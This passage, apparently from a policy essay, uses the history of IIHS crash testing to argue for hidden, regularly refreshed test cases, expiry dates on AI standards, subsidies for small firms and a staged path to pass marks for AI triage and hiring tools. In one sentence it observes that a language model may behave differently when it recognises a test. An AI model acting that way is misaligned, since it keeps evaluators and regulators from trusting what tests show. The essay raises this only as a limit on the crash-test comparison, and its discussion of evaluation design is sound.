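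But the test had stopped distinguishing between cars. In 2021 IIHS introduced a heavier, faster barrier that hit with 82 per cent more energy, and tested 20 small SUVs that had all been rated good in the old test. One was rated good in the new test, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. Because the old standard had become something of a maximum, a shared baseline for AI needs a fixed date for reviewing each pass mark. Publishing full results would also help, because a hospital could then choose a tool that misses 1 per cent of urgent patients over one that barely passes.

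Manufacturers also designed vehicles around the test. In 2012 IIHS began crashing the driver-side front corner of vehicles into a barrier, and within four years 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) found that when the passenger's side was hit instead, only one of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings performed at the level of a good rating. In the worst, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side than the driver's.

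In 2017, IIHS addressed this by introducing a test of the passenger side, which manufacturers had neglected. In the round that FenderBender (2018) reported the following April, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings. The two rounds tested different sets of vehicles, so the comparison is only rough. For AI, hidden and regularly replaced test cases should make it harder for developers to improve only what is tested, and red teams can look for weaknesses that the standard tests miss.

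IIHS also found that two of the SUVs did about equally well on both sides in an older frontal test. It pointed out that manufacturers sell many models worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the same test on the other side. Several authorities could similarly use the same protocol for AI triage tools but keep separate sets of hidden cases, so that a provider could not prepare for all of them by preparing for one.

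The comparison with car crash tests is limited because a language model, unlike a car, may behave differently when it recognises a test. IIHS ratings are also not a legal condition of sale, so they are better evidence for common tests with published results than for binding pass marks.

### Early standards and weak methods

A standard written in 2027 may require methods that researchers abandon in 2029. This risk is greatest when the law presumes that providers who follow the standard comply, because they then have a reason to keep using the old method even after a better one appears.

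A standard that fixes the required result but leaves the technique open reduces this danger. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, prefer threshold-based standards for some requirements because firms can then choose the most efficient way to comply. A triage profile can limit missed patients without specifying whether the provider should use a language model. The test method still has to be common, so it needs a different safeguard, such as an expiry date. Bisconti and Galisai suggest refreshing the collections of simulated threats that testers use. When a new test replaces an old one, a period of overlap lets testers compare old and new results. IIHS published its old and new side ratings together during the changeover and planned to retire the original in 2023.

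Waiting for perfect methods has a cost too, because hospitals and employers are already buying these systems.

### Costs for small firms

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe. Providers of high-risk systems expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of their managers' time. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Small firms were rarely active in the committees that write the standards.

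These forecasts cover compliance as a whole, not just testing, and companies made them before the standards were finished. Kilian runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The two roles carry opposing interests, since the company sells tests and the association's members have to buy them. Still, €200,000 would be a tenth of the revenue of a firm that earns €2 million.

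Small firms should have to meet the same pass mark as large ones, because a system that misses a heart attack is just as dangerous when its maker has 15 employees. Public money is a better way to help them than a lower pass mark. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, recommends targeted subsidies and fewer standards. An authority could also pay for the hidden test cases and charge small providers only for running them.

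### Disagreement about fairness

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and must be judged by a court. A hiring tool with a high impact ratio, for instance, may still have discriminated against a particular applicant.

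This is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof that a tool is lawful, but a weaker one against common measurement, which would give courts better evidence. Gornet and Maxwell also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. Laboratories in two countries could report the same measures for a tool, such as selection rates, error rates and confidence intervals, and each country could apply its own limits. Passing the tests should never prevent a rejected applicant from suing.

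Countries would then sometimes reach different decisions about the same product. That would inconvenience providers, but buyers would know that the countries disagreed about how much error is acceptable, not about how the product performed.

### Which part should come first

Making pass marks binding at once would protect people soonest and give providers a clear target. But if nobody has measured current products on the same cases, the authority has to guess where to set them. A 3 per cent ceiling on missed cases would achieve little if most triage tools already missed only 0.5 per cent, and could remove every useful product if the best missed 4 per cent. China's rules show that a fixed percentage also means little when each provider writes its own questions.

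The alternative is to require common reports first, then common methods, then pass marks. Reports cost the least and can start while experts debate the methods and pass marks. The EU already starts with reports for the largest general models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the code must submit a safety report before release and update it as risks change. IIHS followed a similar order with its passenger-side test. It published a study in 2016, began rating vehicles in 2017 and made an acceptable rating a condition of its highest award for 2018.

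A step-by-step approach may never reach the last step of setting pass marks. New York City's employers have published bias audits since 2023 without having to meet any pass mark. A law could prevent this by setting a deadline for pass marks and a default that applies if the authority misses it. Non-inferiority to current human practice would be a good default for triage, because the authority would need to choose only a margin in advance.

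Authorities could also set standards for some uses sooner than for others. Face recognition and essay marking already have established measures, so pass marks for them could be set quickly. Hiring tools need a period of common reporting first, because employers still disagree about who is qualified. Where nobody yet knows what threshold is safe, Bisconti and Galisai recommend releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and close monitoring. A triage assistant might first run without nurses seeing its output at two hospitals, then advise nurses there, and reach other hospitals only if the number of patients it missed stayed low.
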